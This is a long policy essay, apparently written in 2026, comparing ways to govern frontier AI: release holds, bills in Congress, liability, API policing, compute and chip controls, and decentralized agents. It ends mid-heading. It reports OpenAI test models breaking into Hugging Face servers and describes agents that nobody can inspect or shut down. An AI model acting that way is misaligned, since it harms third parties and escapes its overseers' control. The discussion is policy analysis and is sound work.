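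On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. The company said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but it did not publish the document.

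The administration cited national security as its reason for the June order, writing that frontier models raise new security considerations that several agencies have to handle together. The British tests of Mythos Preview suggest that the concern about hacking was well founded.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials were deciding what standards a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. It considers that this amounted to licensing without clear authority from Congress. It infers that OpenAI agreed to the limited launch partly because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

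That inference is plausible but hard to prove, because OpenAI might have agreed anyway. The description of the system as licensing is easier to accept, because OpenAI said publicly that it had wanted an open launch, but it waited until officials cleared one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reach much the same view in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a review of three federal bills. They write that a formal licensing law would in effect put the administration's existing practice into statute.

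The informal system is worse than an ordinary licence in one respect: a licence applicant can read the standard and appeal against a refusal, but here the framework is secret, which also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts.

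The June controls did not keep Anthropic's Fable series off the market permanently. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

### The White House accord

By September the Hugging Face break-in had increased the pressure for new rules, and several developers were calling for a slower pace. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do, to give their safety staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, to accept outside evaluation, and to have an independent committee of the board review progress.

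Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models, and praised the companies for policing themselves. He said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

The promise to give safety staff more authority addressed a real problem. Around the time of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that, months before the break-in, OpenAI had ignored employees' worries about the security of its models. Requiring a licence to release a model would not have helped those employees, but an outside auditor might have heard about their worries.

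The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance.

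The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The narrowest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks to a few months, so a company could meet the December deadline and still have no findings until spring. The auditors also have no agreed standard to audit against, unless the companies' own January standards are meant to serve as one.

This perimeter consists of whoever signed. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese developer.

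### Three bills in Congress

Congress has moved towards stronger rules but has not passed any. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties for frontier developers, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

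Their next attempt, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee in July. The July version had three tiers, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish reports about it and report incidents.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
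- A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously. Only about five companies would qualify.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King supports this design because it keeps technical standards out of the statute. The verifier would judge whether a company's own safety framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. That makes the rule easy to update, but much then depends on the verifiers, and a verifier with only five possible customers would have good reason to avoid upsetting any of them.

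According to the official summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a Commerce Department official would be in charge of licensing the verifiers and could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. Raising them would keep smaller companies outside the rules as computing gets cheaper, but it would not help with a developer that reaches a dangerous capability on a small budget.

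Two more bills followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a full draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. This table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

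| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can stop a release | The government, if a model is dangerous | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The government, which must approve each covered model first |
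| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes | Approval serves as the standard |

MONITOR is the only full licensing scheme of the three, so a delay by the regulator would keep a model off the market. Under the other two, a developer can release a model unless the government intervenes.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest, partly because its tests would come before a company used a model internally as well as before it sold one. Of the three approaches, it best fits the Hugging Face incident. The bill would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Liability for harm is usually a conduct rule, so SAFE AI would combine the two kinds of regulation in one statute.

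The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but the bill's weakness is that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

For open-weight models, the timing of a test matters more than who carries it out. An approval rule like MONITOR's, or a test before deployment like SAFE AI's, could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model if the developer falls inside the perimeter and the final text does not exempt it. An emergency order after publication would be nearly useless. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a small open-weight developer would only have to file reports and perhaps undergo a yearly audit, because continuous assessment applied only to the largest companies.

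Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been negotiating a separate bill. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), their September draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state laws.

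Trump still opposed federal legislation in late September. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a bill would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor.

### Holding back a release

The events of June 2026 show only that the American government could quickly stop two of the world's leading developers from offering a model to the public. Both companies were American and ran their models on servers they controlled. Anthropic's models had already reached the public, so the government was in effect recalling a product, which it could not have done if the weights had been open.

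Both cases involved only developers under American jurisdiction. A Commerce Department order does not bind Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. If such a company publishes a model as capable as the one the US government is holding back, the delay no longer protects anyone from that capability.

The restrictions also missed the most serious incident of the summer, since a government can control releases well and still know little about what happens inside a company. While officials were deciding when the public could use GPT-5.6, OpenAI was testing a research model with fewer safeguards. The administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in eight days later.

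Whether the delays made anyone safer is harder to determine. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited release, while defenders in Project Glasswing needed two weeks on average to fix a serious software flaw. Many repairs begun on the day of the preview would therefore still have been unfinished when the broad launch was approved. A longer delay would give defenders more time but also keep a useful product from everyone else, and a company facing a delay of several months would have a stronger reason to challenge the government in court.

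## The case for regulating harmful conduct, whatever model is used

Supporters of conduct rules think restricting models targets the wrong thing, because harm comes from what people do with them. A model's size is a poor guide to how it will be used, since a small model can write a convincing fraudulent email and the largest ones do mostly harmless work. A law against fraud applies whether the fraudster used a licensed model, an open-weight one or a stolen copy.

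*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates the point with an attack on a large company. The attacker searches social media for personal details, picks out employees, writes each a personal message, and uses the passwords they give away. Most of these steps look innocent on their own. The attacker's wrapper holds the overall plan, and the model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which could have come from a marketing department. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training.

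The persuasive email example suits their argument because most such emails are harmless. Requests for help making a virus more contagious are much less likely to be innocent, and a model that refuses them inconveniences very few people.

Stoica (2026) compares AI to people in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. Everyone is capable of crime, but governments punish people for the crimes they commit rather than imprisoning everyone as a precaution. Stoica would apply the existing prohibitions on people's conduct to whatever AI does or helps with, and add no new ones. Regulators cannot test a model with tools that do not exist yet, so Stoica wants independent experts to keep assessing how systems behave in the real world.

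The analogy is limited because the threat of prison doesn't deter models, and models, unlike people, can be copied a million times. Stoica also points out that drivers and doctors must qualify before they drive or practice, and would keep pre-release testing as a baseline. Stoica co-founded several AI companies, including Databricks and Anyscale, and so has a financial interest in how governments regulate them.

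Congress has made this kind of choice before. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026).

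Governments can regulate conduct with duties on those who deploy AI, with the criminal and sector laws they already have, and with civil liability.

### Duties that depend on the use

The EU's AI Act already regulates most AI by its use, though it has separate rules for the largest models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. It classes others as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Limited-risk uses are mainly subject to transparency rules, and the rest face almost no obligations. The same model can fall into several levels, depending on how it is used.

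The high-risk rules require a provider to document, before selling a high-risk system, that it is accurate and robust enough for a stated purpose. Stoica objects that nobody can foresee every use, and makes the same objection to tests of frontier models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise the categories. An insurer might use AI to refuse claims or merely to read scanned forms, and those tasks may differ more in risk than insurance does from another industry. The Act partly allows for this by not counting a system in a listed category as high-risk if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk.

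The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules. Rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, now start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities.

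The standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026.

The list of high-risk uses did not change, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that machinery was the only type of product to leave the high-risk regime. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the original rules excessive and complains that the delay only gave Brussels more time. The delay also gives companies more time to launch before the rules start, and a system already on the market by then can generally stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. A company that makes recruitment software therefore has a reason to launch before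 December 2027 and change little afterwards.

The duties on frontier developers could start on time partly because the EU relied on the code of practice rather than formal standards, which the Commission had still not requested for general-purpose models by October 2026. The delay to the high-risk rules therefore came partly from how the EU designed them. A code would have been harder to arrange for those rules, though, because the Commission can negotiate more easily with a few frontier developers than with everyone who makes recruitment software.

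The Omnibus also added a much narrower rule, which took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation was adopted. It prohibits using AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. A user who makes such material breaks the rule whatever system they use, including a lawful one whose safeguards they have evaded. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers may still develop systems that can generate images.

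This is close to a pure conduct rule, and it took effect much sooner than the high-risk rules. It had been in force for only three days by 5 December, so there is no evidence yet of how well governments can enforce it.

### Laws that already exist

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most dangerous industries already have strict rules that apply with or without AI. Their example is self-driving cars, where regulators set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record. Aviation regulators likewise held AI to their existing standards.

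Their counterexample is social media, where recommendation algorithms may have done widespread harm and regulators have been slow to act. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish which vehicle was involved and what went wrong, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms have done to users. Existing law therefore works best when someone can trace the harm to a product or a person.

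New laws may still be needed where existing laws have gaps. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone could oppose licences for frontier models and still support a new law on deepfakes.

### Who pays for the damage

Civil liability requires whoever is legally responsible for a harm to compensate the victim. It takes effect after the harm, but the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

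Suppose a medical app that uses AI tells a patient with chest pain to rest, and the patient has a heart attack. Under negligence, the patient must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The company can win by showing that it tested the app properly. Under strict liability for defective products, the patient must show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury, regardless of how careful the company was.

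Negligence law encourages companies to meet the accepted standard of care, which is a weak incentive in a field with hardly any accepted standards. Strict liability gives them a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, even one that no court has considered. But it also makes them pay for some accidents they could not reasonably have avoided, which may keep useful products off the market.

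In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise, and order the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. One parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

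Strict liability survived in a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, which will make companies liable for defects regardless of fault, according to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) lists software, online services and AI systems among the products covered. The directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later update changes them substantially, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). That exception could matter for AI because developers change their systems often.

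Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than trying to assess every risk in advance. They also warn that liability can discourage development and that victims may struggle to prove what caused their injury. Liability is even weaker against defendants who cannot pay.

### Stout's case for policing access

Conduct rules need someone they can be enforced against, and an anonymous attacker abroad is a poor target. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) suggests that the firms that provide access to models are a better one.

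Stout was writing in July 2026, days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Stout pointed out that the alleged misconduct was fraudulent access to Anthropic's service and the use of export-controlled chips, neither of which a ban on downloading open weights would have prevented.

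Economists who study law use the term "least-cost avoider" for the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. It is cheaper for a landlord to light a staircase than for every visitor to carry a torch, so it makes sense to give the landlord that duty. Stout argues that firms providing access to AI may be in the landlord's position. Customers' software usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to the model and returns its answers. The API's owner can see new accounts, payments, customers' attempts to hide their location and unusual patterns of requests long before a regulator could.

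Stout also argues that if the government restricts open models but tolerates weak API security, it protects the leading companies from competitors that benefited from the leaders' security failures. The leading companies then have less reason to improve their security, and the public bears the risk.

The weights themselves are a bad target, in Stout's view. Copies cost almost nothing and are already all over the world, and a free model has no revenue for sanctions to cut off. American law is also a poor fit:

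- Putting a company on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties under export restrictions, limits what Americans can supply to it. It does not stop them from downloading its model.
- Export rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain freely.
- The main law on emergency economic powers exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

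Restrictions on services and transactions are therefore more likely to survive in court.

Stout was also answering Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending and now works at OpenAI. Ball had argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models and would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Stout replies that free software has not had this effect elsewhere. Linux, a free operating system, became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from what they built on it. Stout says customers will pay for frontier models if they still want them, and that it is ordinary competition if they don't.

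The claim about least cost is plausible for closed models, but Stout does not compare the cost of policing APIs with the cost of the alternatives. The evidence on how well policing APIs works is mixed. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic found them, as Stout's argument predicts, but the laboratories had already obtained a great deal. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so it could easily look like an ordinary customer's.

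It is also unclear what would force a careless company to act. Stout expects better security to arrive sooner than legislation, but the argument about incentives implies that companies need outside pressure. Making them liable for negligent access control would be one way to apply it.

### After the download

If the attacker in the hospital case runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there is no account to close and nobody to notice the requests, so policing access offers no protection at that point.

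If the police cannot find the attacker, the hospital could try to sue the developer, but it would have no claim under the new European directive, which compensates consumers. An injured patient might have a claim, but the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. Courts may have to decide whether a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers is acting commercially. The patient would also have to show that the model was defective, even though the attacker had deliberately removed its safeguards.

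The ban on sexual deepfakes has a similar limit. Providers must prepare for people getting around their safeguards, but only where doing so takes no "significant technical modification". Retraining a model might well count as such a modification. The regulation also acknowledges that a provider's ability to address later misuse depends on how it released the system, and gives open-source release as an example.

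Policing access can still help before an open-weight model is released. If frontier developers stop competitors from distilling their models, the next open-weight model may be less capable or arrive later. But this doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded, or stop a developer from training a strong model without distillation and publishing it.

For everything else, Stout relies on defence. Billions of devices need protection from attacks, and most of their owners will not pay $200 a month for a frontier subscription. Free models that run locally could detect fraudulent emails and check records for signs of a break-in. Partly for this reason, DARPA, the American military's research agency, open-sourced the security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge.

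### Strengthening the targets

The companion argument for resilience is based on the premise that dangerous capabilities will spread. Resilience is a system's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital with tested backups is more resilient to an attack on its records, whichever model the attacker uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. Containing these models would require increasingly intrusive government controls, and a single leak or cheaper training method could defeat the effort. In their 2026 essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier, and they would use those months to strengthen potential targets of attack.

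Kapoor and Narayanan take their main precedent from cybersecurity. When early internet worms spread, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, released fixes faster, and paid people who reported flaws. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, have long been able to find flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download one, yet they became mainly a tool for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites.

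They want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, including AI tools that search their systems for weaknesses. To guard against biological attacks, they would track dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

Most of these measures would help even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about AI. The main exception is promoting open-weight models, which they concede could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend promoting these models cautiously and being ready to change course. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, rejects their view of AI but says their policy conclusions may still be correct. If AI is unusually dangerous, defenders have even more reason to keep up with attackers.

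It is hard to get anyone to build resilience. The Idaho National Laboratory warns that energy, water and health organisations have strong short-term incentives to connect everything to the internet and postpone security. The benefits of resilience are very hard to measure until a disaster happens. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience requires cooperation between legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations, which the American government is bad at arranging. A president can restrict an AI company much more easily. Kapoor and Narayanan consider resilience far less burdensome than strict controls, but they do not estimate the cost of either.

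The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and attention from this work. Attention seems the more likely loss, since delaying a release costs a government little money. The two approaches can also be complementary. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

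### Dangers inside the developer

The main objection to regulating use is that it acts too late. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), compare waiting for AI's problems to become clear with letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. But they also give a reason to distrust early rules. When steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recommend legislating early and revising the rules as evidence comes in.

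Conduct rules can apply before any harm occurs, for example by requiring a company to watch for misuse. The harder problem is that a rule on use may not apply when nobody outside the developer is using the model, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, had already urged policymakers to worry less about misuse of such models and more about losing control of them.

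In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk. They expected a system to prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The break-in weakens that argument, because OpenAI's models reached another company's servers without anyone deciding to trust them with that access. The break-in was not a catastrophe, though, so it does not show how likely one is.

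One reply is that ordinary law also applies to what happens inside a developer. A company may be sued if its models break into someone else's computers, and that risk gives it a reason to build better controls. This argument is less persuasive for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

Another reply is to require developers to be open about their work without making them seek permission for it. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) proposes requiring frontier companies to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents. A government body could inspect the records confidentially and require changes before a problem became a public crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

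Regulating frontier companies would cover research models that a company never intends to sell, but it needs a perimeter, since the law would have to define which companies are at the frontier. Koonin rejects requiring approval before release, because the risks are too broad and the technology changes too fast for a safety test to be reliable. Koonin also warns that badly designed record-keeping can turn into "compliance theater", in which companies produce paperwork that makes nobody safer.

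## The case for placing rules in computing infrastructure

The hospital attacker can hide from the police, but the attack still has to run on somebody's chips. Supporters of infrastructure rules would put a check there, so the rule works even if nobody finds the person who built the system. Screening synthetic DNA orders follows the same idea.

Chips are a better place for rules than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need a lot of equipment and electricity. Governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and it is easy to measure how much computing a chip does. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make the more advanced kinds of chips.

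### Checking who rents the computers

The simplest proposal is the customer check. Before renting out a large number of chips, a cloud company would verify who the customer is, who owns the customer's business and what the chips are for. Ansari rates these checks as near-term, meaning they need some engineering but no new research. Cloud companies already suspend customers and record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing.

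They could use the same records to detect large training runs. A company would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Software can also infer what the chips are doing from signals such as power use and memory traffic. It has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

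A 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Customer checks have since returned through export law. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China requires the importer to screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips over the internet. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that this includes customers who rent the chips through a cloud service. Because the importer is in China, American officials will struggle to confirm that it does the screening.

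If one cloud company turns a customer away, the customer can split the work among several others or go to a country with looser rules. Checking every customer, however small, would at least cover the hospital attacker, though the attacker might respond by using a stolen identity.

### Registering agents

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts from a practical problem with lawsuits. If an AI agent orders goods and never pays, the supplier may not know who sent it. Companies once posed a similar problem. The law now requires each company to register an address where anyone can deliver legal papers, so a supplier can sue it without tracking down the shareholders.

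Hadfield would also require agents to register. If legislators decide that the user or the developer is liable for what an agent does, the register would name that person or company. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. A government could then shut an agent out of legal commerce by cancelling its registration, even if officials could not find the computer it ran on.

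Developers would register frontier models too, making confidential disclosures to the government but not having to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would have to verify the registration, perhaps automatically with each request they send to the model. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should also have to verify its registration.

The obstacle is mostly legal. When Hadfield wrote, the United States had no register specific to AI. Private registers are possible, but they can only govern dealings among their members.

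Registration works against agents that need something from a law-abiding business. An agent that trades goods, for example, needs suppliers, a warehouse and a bank. The agent in the hospital case needed none of these, and a criminal would not register it. Registration would have mattered only if the cloud company had been required to check which agents ran on its servers. *Law-Following AI*, an article arguing that agents should obey the law even when their users tell them not to, suggests technical barriers to keep lawless agents off large-scale computing infrastructure. To use these barriers, someone would have to identify lawless agents before they did anything wrong.

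### Building the rule into the chip

Governments could also require certain features in the chips. The feature closest to use would report a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

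Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has a secure area that could respond to the questions.

Another feature would count the operations a chip performs, which would let a regulator check a developer's figure for training compute. The H100 has counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. A tougher design scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each circuit has an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and only a signed licence can renew it. If the licence does not arrive, the circuits stop working and disable the chip. Under a milder proposal, the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance.

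No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, and four more years before enough chips have it. If work began now, enough chips would therefore have the meter between about 2032 and 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and some of them may leave the meter out.

Remote off-switches also have a political problem because whoever issues the licences could disable another country's computers. Many governments would refuse to depend on such chips. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

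### Controls while a model runs

The company that runs a model can also intervene each time the model receives a request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion paper from September, lists 20 such controls. Major providers already offer commercial products for 15 of them. The table shows some of the 20.

| Control | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request logs | Connect each request to a customer | In use |
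| Usage metering | Measures the text going in and out, and the model's reasoning in between | In use |
| Output filters | Block prohibited answers | In use |
| Agent permissions | Limit which tools an agent can use and what it can do with them | In use |
| Off-switch | Suspends a running system | In use |
| Secure-enclave attestation | Proves which model produced an answer, by running it in a sealed part of the chip | About 2 to 3 years away |
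| Cryptographic proof | Proves the same thing mathematically, without revealing the model or the request | About 5 to 10 years away |

"In use" means only that a provider has the product, and a regulator would need more than that. A company may filter its model's answers to protect its reputation, but outsiders still have no good way to confirm that the filter is on.

Ansari compared the controls with 12 kinds of opponent, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as the user or the company running the model. The controls work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Retraining a model removes the safeguards inside it, but controls outside it, such as account checks, can survive. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the controls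 and agreed exactly on five.

The ratings cover models that a commercial provider runs for its customers. The cloud company in the hospital case only rented out servers, so it might not have known that a model was running.

### When there is nobody to address

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) consider what happens when no company can apply such controls. They divide an AI system into six layers, each of which can be controlled by one party or by no one.

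| Layer | Most centralised | Most decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only chosen partners can use the model | Altered copies circulate freely |
| Training | A developer uses its own chips | Strangers train a model together over the internet |
| Compute | A commercial cloud company | Open markets where anyone can sell computing time |
| Wrapper | The provider sets the instructions and tools | Agents change their own settings |
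| Identity | A verified person is behind the agent | Nobody can trace a person behind it |
| Ownership | One owner can shut the system down | Nobody can override it |

A system can escape control without falling in the right-hand column in every row. For example, an agent may run on an ordinary cloud service today and move to an open market as soon as the authorities take an interest in it.

Hu and Rong's extreme case is Spore.fun, a cryptocurrency project they have studied. Its agents issue their own digital tokens, pay for their own computing, and create new agents once the tokens are worth enough. The agents run inside sealed hardware, and according to Hu and Rong, even the people who launched them cannot inspect them, take their money, or stop them. The project has produced five generations of agents. It shows that such a system is possible, but provides little evidence about whether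 one could do serious harm.

Hu and Rong identify two gaps in ordinary regulation. An accountability gap exists when the authorities cannot find anyone responsible for a system. An incapacitation gap exists when they have found the responsible person, but that person cannot change the system or turn it off.

Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency by pooling many people's money and paying it out again. It runs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, or shared record kept by thousands of computers. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The program kept running because no one could switch it off.

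Hu and Rong conclude that punishment had no effect on the running code. But they also cite research showing that American sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through Tornado Cash, because the companies that connected people to it complied. The government could not stop the program but made it much harder to use. This supports regulating intermediaries even when regulators cannot control the system itself.

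Laws, licences and audits all work by telling somebody what to do. Hu and Rong argue that this succeeds only if the authorities have jurisdiction over that person and can identify them and see whether they comply. The person must also be able to change the system. Even a law requiring "privacy by design" is an instruction to the people who build the product.

Hu and Rong want to move from policy to protocol, meaning technical rules built into the systems that agents depend on. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate an activity and rules that create one. A speed limit regulates driving, and drivers can break it and pay a fine. The rules of chess create the game, so moving a rook diagonally does not count as a move. Hu and Rong want a forbidden action by an agent to fail in the same way, with no need to punish anyone.

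Two draft standards for Ethereum show how infrastructure can enforce rules on AI agents. ERC-8004 creates a register of agents, and an unregistered agent cannot build a reputation or be found by customers who use the register. ERC-8183 holds back payment for a job until an evaluator approves the work. Neither is widely used, and they affect only the agents that do business through them.

Whoever designs such a protocol gains a lot of power, often with less oversight than a government agency. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions for it to be acceptable:

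- Legitimacy: the designers need democratic authority for the limits they impose. Votes by people who hold a digital token are a poor substitute, since the largest holders dominate and few others take part.
- Contestability: people must be able to challenge the rules and get them changed.
- Transparency: the public needs a readable account of the protocol's values and trade-offs as well as its code.
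- Non-domination: no designer, wealthy token holder or operator should be able to use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

They acknowledge that no existing proposal satisfies all four. Contestability is especially difficult for a blockchain, because voters cannot correct a program that nobody can tamper with.

### Who could impose a protocol

Somebody has to write the protocol and get people to use it, and it is hard to see how regulators could impose one if they cannot find anyone to give orders to. Hu and Rong answer that regulators can still find the parties that build what agents run on, such as secure chip makers, the groups that maintain blockchains and the bodies that certify hardware. This answer is reasonable, because an agent with no traceable owner may still run on a chip from a well-known company.

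But this makes their proposal more like ordinary regulation than it first appears, because a government that orders a chip maker to add a feature is still telling somebody what to do. The protocol is an infrastructure rule, so it needs both an addressable party and a chokepoint.

Blockchains make a poor chokepoint. Hu and Rong concede that an agent can move to one with looser rules, and an agent doesn't need a blockchain to attack a hospital. Their own account of decentralised computing includes a model with 27 billion parameters running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. A feature added to future chips would not affect the computers people already own.

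Advanced chips are a better place for rules because few companies can make them. The United States has tried to control where they go since October 2022, when it first restricted their export to China.

### How restricted chips reached China

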